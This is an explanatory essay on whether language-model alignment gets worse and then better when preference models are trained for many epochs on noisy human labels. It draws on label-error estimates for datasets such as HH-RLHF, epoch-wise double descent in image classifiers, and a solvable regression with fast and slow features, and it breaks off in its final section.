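# Does alignment get worse and then better during training on noisy human feedback?

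## Preference labels, their errors, and what a training curve measures

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of writing, then tune it to give answers that people want, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, call RLHF the predominant approach and list GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the models that rely on it. Many of the comparisons are wrong because people get tired, misread answers, are swayed by confident prose, or judge inconsistently from one week to the next.

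When image classifiers are trained on data with some wrong labels, their error on new images can fall, then rise, then fall again as training continues. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one full pass over the training data. Alignment quality here means how well a model performs on prompts outside its training data, according to the judgment people meant to express. If it also got worse and then better, a developer who stopped training when quality first declined might be stopping too early. Testing for this pattern requires knowing how labels go wrong, what "training for longer" means, and how far to trust a curve when the test labels are also faulty.

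### How people label pairs

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version of the procedure, used to build a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Two models answer the same prompt. Three to five annotators independently choose one of six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or reject the pair because neither answer is valid. They also write a sentence or two of justification. The team keeps the three judgments that agree most, discards the pair if those three still differ too much, and otherwise averages them. The team releases pairs that average to a tie but doesn't train on them. Each remaining pair has a preference label, a record of which answer was rated higher.

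To learn from such records, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden quality score r, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of zero gives a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs an estimate of r. Training adjusts it to lower the average, over all labelled pairs, of

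loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Once the reward model has learned the general pattern, mislabelled pairs supply much of the remaining loss. If the model ranks a pair correctly with a reward gap of 3, the pair adds 0.05 to the loss when its label is right and 3.05 when its label is wrong, about as much as sixty correctly labelled pairs. A network with enough capacity can lower the remaining loss by memorizing the mislabelled pairs one at a time. Fitting every label in this way, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation.

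### Random flips, hard pairs and shared mistakes

The simplest kind of noise is the random flip, in which every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, regardless of which pair is being compared. A misclick is a fair example. Experimenters like random flips because they can inject them at a known rate and the mathematics is easy.

Human labeling errors tend to cluster on pairs that are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by setting the chance of a correct label to σ(k × gap), where the gap is the true difference in quality and k measures how careful the annotator is. At k = 0 the labels are random, and as k grows they approach perfect accuracy. At k = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the standard loss assumes. That loss therefore already allows for some noise on close pairs, and problems start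 when the reward model memorizes individual labels instead of learning the probability of each preference.

There is some direct evidence for the clustering. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeats. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% when they had said "slightly better". If errors on the two days were independent and equally likely, 68% agreement would mean that about one label in five differs from the person's own settled preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even the "much better" choices changed about a quarter of the time, though ten people is a small sample.

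Annotators also share some mistakes, which checking their agreement does not expose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes two familiar ones: longer answers look more helpful, and a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one. In an audit for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of hallucination in language models, two raters had both mislabelled 19 replies as "incorrect" when the replies only asked for missing information and belonged in another category. Agreement among machine annotators calls for the same caution. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement above 90% among language models labelling preference pairs, against nearly 80% among people. The higher figure could reflect better judgment or only more similar biases.

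Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and concluded that taste or an unclear prompt played a part in over 75% of them. For example, one reader wants 50 words about a gift necklace and another wants 350. A majority vote makes one of those tastes the label, but more careful annotation wouldn't reveal a correct one. So a preference label can be wrong only relative to the judgment the developer intended to collect, and for some pairs that judgment doesn't exist.

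### How many labels are wrong

The public datasets have no verified correct labels, so every estimate of label error relies on a proxy. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreements between annotators. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model trained on the same data gives it a low probability. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, counted the pairs on which a trained reward model still scored the rejected answer higher. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, showed a strong language model each pair beside a similar pair whose label seemed to conflict, and asked it to arbitrate.

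| Dataset | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training pairs | Arbiter faults the label | 14.9% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | Arbiter faults the label | 18.4% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Reward model contradicts the label | 26% | Revel and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab flags the label | 38.97% | Pan and colleagues, *Optimal Transport* |
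| SHP | Cleanlab flags the label | 47.77% | Pan and colleagues, *Optimal Transport* |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab flags the label | 6.09% | Pan and colleagues, *Optimal Transport* |
| HelpSteer | Cleanlab flags the label | 3.58% | Pan and colleagues, *Optimal Transport* |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab flags the label | 1.44% | Pan and colleagues, *Optimal Transport* |
| MultiPref | Annotators split | 39% | Zhang and colleagues |
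| HelpSteer2 | Annotators split | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |

HH-RLHF, a collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, appears four times, with rates from 15% to 39%. The highest rate, from Pan and colleagues, is the least convincing. They list 321,600 samples for a dataset with 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that Cleanlab judged each answer alone as "chosen" or "rejected", and an answer alone often doesn't show whether the other one was better. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-image dataset, points out that Cleanlab's method also relies on errors being rare. If errors are frequent and all lean the same way, a model learns the mistaken convention and becomes confident in it, so Cleanlab can flag few labels even when many are wrong.

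The 26% includes both bad labels and the reward model's own errors, though bad labels seem to account for a good part of it. A separate language model agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. These percentages depend on how strict the judging model is. When Song and colleagues gave flagged and random test pairs to three different models, any two of them agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs. A reasonable guess is that between one in seven and one in four HH-RLHF labels are wrong.

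Reported agreement is much higher in newer datasets. Wang and colleagues give a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but they computed it after dropping outlying judgments and contentious pairs, which accounts for part of the high figure. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after filtering and review. Such filtering removes random slips and close calls but not the mistakes that annotators share, so the errors left in a well-filtered dataset are likely to be systematic.

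### Three processes under one name

"Training on human feedback" can refer to any of three processes, and a curve from one of them says little about the others.

In reward modelling, a network trains on labelled pairs, perhaps passing over them many times, so progress is naturally measured in epochs. This setting is the closest to image classification, where a model also trains on a fixed set of examples, some with wrong labels, and can memorize them.

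In policy optimization, the reward model stays fixed and a second model changes, namely the language model that writes the answers, known as the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The unit here is the optimization step. The policy never sees a preference label, so it has none to interpolate; label errors reach it only through the scores. Developers usually restrain the process with a penalty:

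maximize: average r(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average of log(policy's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability of it) over answers the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the starting model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. A smaller β allows a larger divergence.

Direct training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, using β × log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability) in place of the score r. The policy then trains directly on the noisy labels, but often for only one epoch.

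The scale can differ greatly within a single project. In their experiments on noisy preferences, Pan and colleagues trained a small reward network for up to 600 epochs, with early stopping, and then ran the policy for 20 steps.

Quality on held-out data, which is kept out of training, could change in several ways along any of these axes. It could rise steadily, perhaps levelling off. It could peak and then decline, as in overoptimization, where the score that training optimizes keeps rising while true quality falls. Or it could decline and then improve. Only this last pattern would count as recovery, and only if it appears within one run on unchanged data. If a developer cleans the labels halfway through and quality then improves, the cleaning is the more likely cause.

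The shape of the curve also depends on what is measured. Song and colleagues tracked one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF over 14 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and found that the model got steadily better at ranking held-out pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare summaries written by their models with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell, with many runs peaking within the first quarter of an epoch. The two studies differed in data and models as well as in measurement. But Rafailov and colleagues also found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and answer quality for DPO, so a steady gain in ranking accuracy is weak evidence that the answers are getting better.

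### What faulty test labels do to the curve

Held-out pairs usually come from the same annotators as the training pairs and contain the same errors. For random flips the effect is easy to work out. A model's choice matches the recorded label either when the model is right and the label is intact, or when the model is wrong and the label happens to be wrong too:

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × clean accuracy + ε × (1 − clean accuracy) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × clean accuracy

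If a random quarter of the test labels are flipped (ε = 0.25), a model that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, and a perfect one scores 75%. Every change in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so a real six-point drop shows up as three points. This factor is positive as long as ε is below one half, so random flips cannot turn a rise into a fall. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove the general version for any number of classes. They plotted an image classifier's noisy accuracy against its clean accuracy after every epoch, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line. Random flips shrink the signal but leave the sampling error about as large, so detecting a small recovery takes many more test pairs.

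In experiments by Song and colleagues, a DPO-trained model scored 68.45% on the raw HH-RLHF test set. If 18.4% of those labels were random flips, the formula gives a clean accuracy of about 79%. Removing the 191 label errors they had confirmed raised the score only to 69.19%, but an 18.4% error rate would imply nearly 1,600 errors.

Label errors that cluster on hard pairs can make measured accuracy fall while true accuracy rises, even if the flip rate is below one half everywhere. For example, a test set might be half easy pairs with 5% of labels flipped and half hard pairs with 40% flipped. If a model gains 10 points on the hard pairs between two checkpoints and loses 5 on the easy ones, its true accuracy rises by 2.5 points overall. The noisy labels multiply the gain by 0.2 and the loss by 0.9, so measured accuracy falls by 1.25 points. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform random flips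 are the only noise for which choosing the model with the best score on noisy labels always gives the one with the best score on clean labels.

In practice, results are often better than that. Toner and Storkey trained neural networks on ten noisy image datasets, with several kinds of noise, and stopped each run when accuracy on a noisy validation set stopped improving. In 93% of settings, this matched or beat stopping by clean labels, within the margin of error. This depended on the correct label staying the most likely one for every input. As soon as that condition failed, the two stopping methods gave different results.

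Shared mistakes cross that threshold because most annotators choose the wrong answer on the affected pairs. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong because annotators favoured the longer answer, a checkpoint that ranks every pair correctly scores 80%. A later checkpoint that has learned the same bias, and gets exactly those pairs wrong, scores 100%. If further training then removed the bias, the measured curve would show a rise followed by a decline, even though quality had fallen and then recovered.

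## Image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels

The idea that further training can repair damage done by earlier training comes from image classification. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained networks on photographs, some of them deliberately mislabeled, and continued long after most practitioners would have stopped.

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and frogs. In the main experiment, each training image had a 20% chance of getting a wrong label, chosen at random from the other nine classes. The team assigned these labels once and kept them for the whole run, so a frog mislabeled "cat" had that label on every pass and a network could memorize the error. The networks were versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, and differed only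 in width, the number of filters in each layer. The standard ResNet18 has width 64. The team trained each network for up to 4,000 epochs with the Adam optimizer and measured error against the correct labels of the test images.

How test error changed during training depended on the size of the network. The smallest networks could not memorize the wrong labels, and their test error kept falling throughout training. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the training set by the end of the run. Their test error fell and then rose, so it was better to stop early. In the large networks, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the time the network had fitted nearly every training label, and then fell again. The curve kept this shape with two other optimizers and three schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the peak came earlier or later depending on when the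 network fitted the training labels.

The second descent over epochs seems to require added label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues did not find one in any noise-free setting they checked, although some of those settings showed a peak in test error when they compared finished networks of increasing size. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ResNet18 experiment with 0%, 10% and 20% wrong labels. Test accuracy dipped and recovered at 10% and more deeply at 20%, but did not dip when all the labels were correct.

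### Effective model complexity

To explain the peak, Nakkiran and colleagues define a quantity that belongs to the whole training procedure and not just to the network. The effective model complexity (EMC) of a procedure T is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n examples is at most δ

Here δ is a small tolerance, which the team sets at 0.1 as a rule of thumb. Training a network for 500 epochs counts as a different procedure from training it for 50, and has a higher EMC because the extra training lets the network fit more examples. Wrong labels are harder to fit, so adding label noise lowers the EMC and delays interpolation.

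In the 20% experiment, a network that classified every training image correctly would disagree with about 10,000 of the 50,000 labels, for a training error of 20%. To get below 10%, it has to memorize at least 5,000 of the wrong labels, so a run crosses that threshold partway through memorizing them.

The team hypothesizes that the effect of more training depends on how the effective model complexity (EMC) compares with the size of the training set. More training lowers the test error when the EMC is well below or well above that size, but may raise or lower it when the two are about equal. A large network passes through all three regimes in one run, whereas a medium one finishes near the point where the two are equal and a small one never reaches it.

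Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for why the threshold is a bad place to stop. When a network can only barely fit the training set, there is in effect one way to do it, and fitting the wrong labels disrupts the network's answers on everything else. When a network has spare capacity, many solutions fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels and still performs well on new images. A voting experiment supports this. The team trained groups of five ResNets with 15% label noise, gave each network its own random draw of wrong labels, and took the most common answer. Voting helped most for networks near the critical size, as one would expect if their mistakes came largely from accidental responses to their own noise. Theory supports the intuition for linear models, but the team calls the mechanism in deep networks an open problem.

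Stephenson and Lee (2021) dispute the account in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*. They trained a ResNet18 in the usual way and, at many points in training, replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of the values they would reach if that layer alone trained forever. The rise and second fall in test error disappeared at every noise rate they tried, up to 40%, and the error was as low as or lower than with ordinary training. They regard this as a counterexample because the modified procedure also goes from fitting part of the training set to fitting all of it, but without a peak in test error.

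The counterexample is weaker than it seems, because the hypothesis allows a peak near the threshold but does not require one. That flexibility is also a flaw, since it makes the hypothesis hard to refute and means developers can't use it to predict whether more training will help or hurt. Stephenson and Lee's own explanation is that networks learn some useful features late, an idea that the regression in the next section makes precise.

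### How much noise, and how wide a network

The error can fall a second time without getting back to its earlier minimum, in which case the developer should still have kept the early checkpoint. Stephenson and Lee mapped out where a second descent happens and where it is large enough to be worthwhile. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at four widths, with noise rates from 0% to 10%, and averaged ten runs for every combination.

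| Width | Second descent | Noise rates at which the end of training was best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Little or none | No worthwhile second descent |
| 32 | Little or none | No worthwhile second descent |
| 64 (standard) | From about 2.5% noise | 2.5% to 5% |
| 92 | From about 2.5% noise | 2.5% to 7.5% |

Without label noise, the test error fell steadily at every width. At 2.5% noise, the temporary rise in test error was about as small as the normal variation between epochs. At 10%, the two wider networks had a pronounced second descent, but the first minimum was lower. Training past the rise led to a lower test error only at noise levels between 2.5% and 10%.

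Nakkiran and colleagues, however, cite their own results at 10% noise as a case where a model can do better at the end of training than at the first minimum. They trained their ResNets with Adam, and the caption to those results gives a width of 128, while Stephenson and Lee used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer, and networks no wider than 92. Width alone might explain the disagreement. The range of noise levels at which training past the first minimum helped grew from 5% to 7.5% as width increased from 64 to 92, so it could plausibly reach 10% at 128.

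Training time may also matter. Stephenson and Lee note that the second descent approaches its final value very slowly, so the result can depend on when a run ends. The difference in how the two teams added label noise can't be the explanation. Stephenson and Lee gave the selected images completely random labels, about a tenth of which would be correct by chance, so their nominal 10% noise was closer to 9%. Less noise should have favoured the end of training, but the end of training still did worse.

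### Networks that never recovered

Work from 2026 makes the second descent look less dependable. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked the memorization of wrong labels epoch by epoch. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units. They used the Adam optimizer for 200 epochs and averaged ten runs at each noise rate.

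| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of the best | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Share of wrong labels memorized at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109.1 | 98.5% | None to memorize |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 96.2% |

With 20% wrong labels, the network at epoch 5 still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images. It had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 11, half by epoch 18 and nine tenths by epoch 44. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had memorized many wrong labels, then fell as it memorized more. The memorized labels caused errors on new images almost in proportion to their number, so final accuracy was not far above the share of training labels that were correct: 85.5% with 80% correct labels,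 65.9% with 60% and 43% with 40%.

Accuracy did not recover within 200 epochs even when the network interpolated the noisy training labels, which Baygorrea and Gomes define as matching at least 99.9% of them. None of the noisy runs in the table, which used Adam, reached that threshold, so they may have stopped too soon to recover. But when Baygorrea and Gomes trained the same network with SGD, every run reached it. With noisy labels this took until about epoch 113 to 122, which left some 80 epochs for a recovery. At noise rates from 20% to 80%, the SGD runs still finished an average of 39.8 points below their best accuracy, compared with 40.3 points for Adam.

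Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three multilayer perceptrons for far longer, using CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest, with six hidden layers, ran for 100,000 epochs and the two smaller ones for a million. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. Then it began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, when it started to fall. The medium network's test loss levelled off. The smallest network's test loss rose and never came back down.

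All three networks ended up fitting the wrong labels about equally well, so fitting them was not enough to cause a recovery. The largest network also began to recover before it had finished fitting them. Kubo and colleagues identify the second descent in the test loss, which depends on a network's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. The loss can therefore fall because a network has become less confident in its wrong answers, even if it gives just as many of them.

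Kubo and colleagues describe their three networks as matching the large, medium and small cases of 2019, but they match only loosely. The small 2019 networks improved steadily because they could not fit the wrong labels, while Kubo's smallest network fit them and got worse. It behaved more like the medium 2019 networks, which have enough capacity to memorize wrong labels but not enough to do so without harm. The MNIST network may belong in that group too, since it also has only two hidden layers. Short training is a less convincing explanation for the MNIST result than the epoch counts suggest. Kubo's learning rate was a hundredth of the one Baygorrea and Gomes used with Adam, and the learning rate largely sets the size of Adam's updates. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives about 7 for Kubo's largest network at the start of its recovery and 47 for a full MNIST run.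 This comparison is crude because the tasks differ, but it doesn't suggest that the MNIST runs were short.

Kubo and colleagues studied a network that did recover, comparing its average internal signals for correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class. These signals grew more different in the later layers as the network learned the wrong labels. The team proposes that the network handles the mislabelled images along separate paths and so keeps its general knowledge of frogs intact. That would fit the 2019 intuition, but the medium network separated the two kinds of image about as well and did not recover. The team also found a single unit in the largest network whose activity became very large at about the time the recovery began. Similar units appeared in the smaller networks near the end of their million epochs, without a recovery. The team did not test whether removing such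 a unit would change the outcome.

Chou and colleagues studied the decline in ResNet18 by examining the network's last layer, which turns features into an answer, separately from the earlier layers. At intervals they fitted a new linear classifier to the features and compared it with the network's own last layer. The new classifier was more accurate on the correct labels, and its accuracy levelled off while the whole network's was falling. Much of the information about the true class therefore survived the decline, but the last layer used it poorly. This agrees with Stephenson and Lee's finding that changing only the last layer removes the dip. However, by another of Chou's measures, the classes did become harder to tell apart in the features during the decline.

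### Does it happen in ordinary training?

Chou and colleagues argue that clean examples of double descent seldom arise in real training, and that researchers produce them with unusual setups, such as adding wrong labels. They advise caution about conclusions from these setups when they stray too far from standard practice. Double descent in these experiments also takes thousands of passes over the same data, which is just as unusual. A large language model in pretraining typically sees most of its text once or a few times, so it has little chance to memorize individual errors and then recover.

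Preference training is arguably an exception on both counts. Real datasets often contain wrong labels, as Nakkiran and colleagues note, and HH-RLHF is one example. Preference datasets are also small enough that repeated passes take little compute. Pan and colleagues, for instance, trained for up to 600 epochs.

The reply shows that the conditions can occur together outside the laboratory, but not that they produce a recovery there. All the second descents described here came from errors that experimenters had added at random. CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, provides a small test of natural errors, because Stephenson and Lee describe its labels as much noisier or more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues found no second descent over epochs on CIFAR-100 until they added noise of their own. The natural errors may have been too few, or of the wrong kind,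 to cause one.

Early stopping also hides double descent, because a run that ends when validation accuracy first declines can't show a recovery. Pan and colleagues used early stopping. The rarity of double descent in practice is therefore weaker evidence against it than it would be if developers routinely trained through a decline. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that many of the effects they report disappear with well-timed early stopping. If a developer can already find the first minimum in test error, the second descent matters only if it reaches a lower error.

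### What a preference-training run would have to share

To show the same recovery, a preference run would need a fixed set of labelled examples and enough passes over them to memorize the wrong ones. Policy optimization doesn't use a fixed set, so any recovery there would need a different explanation. Reward modelling and DPO do, but the number of passes is an obstacle. Baygorrea and Gomes's network took about 11 epochs to memorize a tenth of its wrong labels, and the recoveries in the other experiments came after hundreds or thousands of epochs. These counts don't transfer directly, because a large pretrained model may memorize much faster than a small network that starts from random weights. But a run that ends after one epoch probably stops before a second descent could start.

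The model would also need much more capacity than memorization requires. A reward model with billions of parameters and 100,000 comparisons presumably has enough. But Kubo's smallest network never recovered, even though it had about 3.7 million parameters for 50,000 images, so parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model has enough capacity.

The noise rate would have to be high enough to cause a decline but low enough for the recovery to justify further training. In Stephenson and Lee's experiments, that range was roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, well below the estimates for HH-RLHF. Preference data is probably even further from that range than the percentages suggest, because a wrong label does more harm when there are only two options. With 20% random errors, the correct label is 36 times as common as any particular wrong one when there are ten classes (80% against 2.2%), but only four times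 as common when there are two (80% against 20%).

Finally, the errors would have to be scattered, so that a model can fit them only by memorizing individual examples. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested patterned errors, where every wrong label was the next digit up. With 40% of labels wrong, the network already predicted the next digit for about 19% of the training images after one epoch, whether or not those images were mislabeled, so it had learned the error as a rule long before it memorized anything. If many annotators share a preference for longer answers, the resulting errors are closer to this pattern than to random flips. A reward model could learn that preference in the first pass, and later passes over the same labels would not push it to unlearn the preference.

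## A regression that learns at two speeds

A model that has got worse during training could improve again without unlearning anything, if what it learned later helped more than the earlier damage hurt. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, show how this can happen in linear regression and argue that it also explains epoch-wise double descent in image classifiers. The regression is simple enough that we can write a formula for its error at every moment of training, see which conditions produce a second descent, and ask whether preference data could meet them.

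### Why each feature's error falls and then rises

In the model, each example has several independent features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The learner estimates the weights by gradient descent. It starts with every weight at zero and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the squared error on a fixed training set.

Each step closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a weight's current value and the value that best fits the training data. That fraction, k, is the step size times the feature's variance, so weights on features that vary more across examples converge faster. After t steps, roughly e^(−kt) of the original gap remains.

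The best-fitting value isn't quite the true one, because noise in the labels has shifted it. A learner that has covered 90% of the distance has picked up 90% of the signal and 90% of the shift. Squaring and averaging gives the expected error on new examples. For features in groups that share a speed, it is

R(t) = sum over groups of [ s² e^(−2kt) + v (1 − e^(−kt))² ]

Here s² is the strength of a group's signal, and v is the error its noise adds once the learner has fitted that noise completely. The formula omits the constant that noise in the test labels would add. The first term falls over time and the second rises, so each group's error follows a U shape with its lowest point at t = ln(1 + s²/v) / k. If two groups have very different speeds, they reach their lowest points at very different times, and the total error can dip twice.

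This account applies even to models too small to memorize their data. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that the formula is accurate when examples far outnumber features. One of their simulations used 4,200 examples and 700 features, 600 of which were learned a hundred times faster than the other 100. The formula slightly underestimated the measured error but otherwise described the curve well. A model with 700 weights can't fit 4,200 noisy labels exactly, so interpolation can't explain the curve's shape. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, place the peak near the point where the network can only just fit its training set.

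### A worked example

Take a fast group with k = 1, s² = 1 and v = 0.5, and a slow group with k = 0.01, s² = 1 and v = 0.1.

| Time t | Error from fast group | Error from slow group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1.2 | 0.335 | 0.976 | 1.311 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.923 | 1.405 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.883 |
| 240 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.591 |
| End | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 |

By t = 1.2, the learner has fit most of the fast group's signal and very little of the slow group's. Over the next few steps, fitting the rest of the fast group's noise adds about 0.15 to the error, while progress on the slow group removes only 0.05, so the total error peaks at about 1.41. After that, the learner has almost nothing left to fit in the fast group, and learning the slow group's signal lowers the error to 0.59 before fitting that group's noise raises it slightly.

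The fast group's error never comes back down. It contributes 0.5 at the end, more than it did at t = 1.2, and accounts for most of the final error. The total error doesn't fall below its earlier low until about t = 10.5. If the same relative timing held for a real run whose quality first peaked after one epoch, the developer would have to train for about nine epochs to do better.

### What a second descent needs

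Without noise (both values of v set to zero), the error falls steadily towards zero. If the two groups instead swap their values of v, so that the slow group has the larger one, the error falls to 0.43 at about t = 110, then climbs to 0.60 and stays there. A second descent therefore needs noise that the learner fits quickly and useful signal that it learns late.

Olmin and Lindsten (2024) prove in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* that, with two groups in a linear regression, a second descent can occur only if the fast group's error rises and begins to level off before the slow group reaches its low point. The worked example meets this condition, since the levelling off begins at t = 1.8 and the low point comes at t = 240. The condition is not sufficient, however. The swapped example also meets it, with times of 3.1 and 110, but has no second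 descent because the fast group's rise is too small to outweigh the slow group's progress.

With everything else as in the table, the bump appears only if the noise in the fast group, v, is above about 0.2. If v is above about 1.5, the bump is so large that the later low point is worse than the early one, and the developer should have stopped early.

A penalty on large weights can also prevent the recovery without preventing the decline. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues analysed a similar regression with this penalty in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021). With a small penalty, the error fell, rose and fell again. An intermediate penalty still let the learner overfit the fast features but kept it from learning the slow ones, so the error fell, then rose and did not fall again. A large penalty prevented the overfitting as well. They found a similar pattern in a ResNet18 trained on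 images, 15% of which had wrong labels.

### Removing the bump

If the bump comes from U-shaped curves that reach their low points at different times, lining up those points should remove it. Heckel and Yilmaz do this by giving each feature its own step size. The depth of a group's low point, s²v / (s² + v), doesn't depend on the step size, so changing the step size changes when the low point occurs but not how deep it is.

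In the worked example, the slow group would have to learn about 218 times as fast for both groups to reach their low points together, at t = 1.1. The total error would then be 0.33 + 0.09 = 0.42. The best error with the original speeds was 0.59, so training longer recovers only part of what better step sizes would give.

In practice nobody knows the signal and noise in each feature, and in a neural network changing one weight affects the updates to all the others. Heckel and Yilmaz therefore adjust step sizes by layer. In a two-layer network, the second layer learned faster than the first, and cutting its step size by a factor of 80 removed the double descent and lowered the error. The same approach worked when they slowed the last layer of a five-layer image network trained with 20% wrong labels, and when they slowed the later half of a ResNet18. They have no theory for these two larger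 networks, so the results show that relative learning speeds matter but don't establish that the mechanism is the same as in the regression.

The two-layer experiment also makes the role of noise less clear, because its labels contained no noise. Heckel and Yilmaz prove a bound for such networks in which the rising term depends on the labels as a whole, not only on their errors. A network can therefore overfit a small set of correct labels, even though the linear formula predicts steady improvement in that case.

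### Noise only in the fast directions

Stephenson and Lee build a different solvable regression. All their features have the same true variance, so differences in learning speed arise only by chance, because some combinations of features vary more than others in a finite sample. They add noise only to the combinations with above-average variance in the sample, which are the ones learned fastest.

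The result depends on the amount of noise and on the ratio of features to examples. With little noise, the error falls steadily or nearly steadily. Above one noise threshold, a second descent appears and ends lower than the first. Above a higher threshold, the second descent still appears, but stopping early gives the lower error. These outcomes occur in the same order as in the worked example, and they match the narrow range of useful noise rates that Stephenson and Lee found in image classifiers.

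This model produces a second descent only when there are about as many features as examples, probably because its slow directions arise by chance. The smallest variances in a sample of this kind come close to zero only when the two numbers are nearly equal. Heckel and Yilmaz's account doesn't need this condition because it builds the difference in speed into the features themselves.

Stephenson and Lee found no second descent at any setting when they spread the noise evenly over all directions. The slow directions barely vary in the training sample but vary normally in new data, so an error in their weights adds a lot to the test error. Evenly spread noise therefore makes them the most harmful directions to fit. Stephenson and Lee argue informally that randomly wrong labels don't affect all directions equally, but they leave open which kind of noise best represents real mislabelling.

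### Evidence from deep networks

To test whether late-learned features cause the second descent, Stephenson and Lee removed fine detail from noisy training images by keeping only their largest principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between images. When they kept the top 100 components, which hold 90% of the variance, the double descent disappeared and test error got worse, though a ResNet18 could still fit the altered training set. We would expect this if the network had been learning something useful from the fine detail late in training, but removing detail also changes the task in other ways.

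Kubo and colleagues object that differences in learning speed can't explain why a network does well on new images while fitting its wrong labels perfectly. But the regression also improves with its fitted noise still in place, so the network's recovery alone doesn't rule out that explanation. The formula does predict that the damage from the noise is permanent. If a network's wrong labels did less harm as training went on, as Kubo and colleagues' separate paths would allow, the regression would leave out part of the explanation.

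A measurement by Chou and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this account. As their ResNet18 recovered, its features came to match the wrong training labels better than the correct ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that noise was dominating the updates to the last layer, which is not what we would expect if the recovery came from learning useful features late. Differences in speed probably contribute to double descent in deep networks, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the only cause.

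### Could preference labels behave this way?

Applied to a reward model, this suggests that length and tone are learned quickly and correctness slowly. Length is easy to compute and applies to every pair, while knowing some chemistry helps only with the few pairs about chemistry. Olmin and Lindsten give another reason to expect this order. In a two-layer linear network, how fast a feature is learned depends on how strongly it correlates with the labels as well as on its variance, so a cue that annotators reward everywhere would be learned faster.

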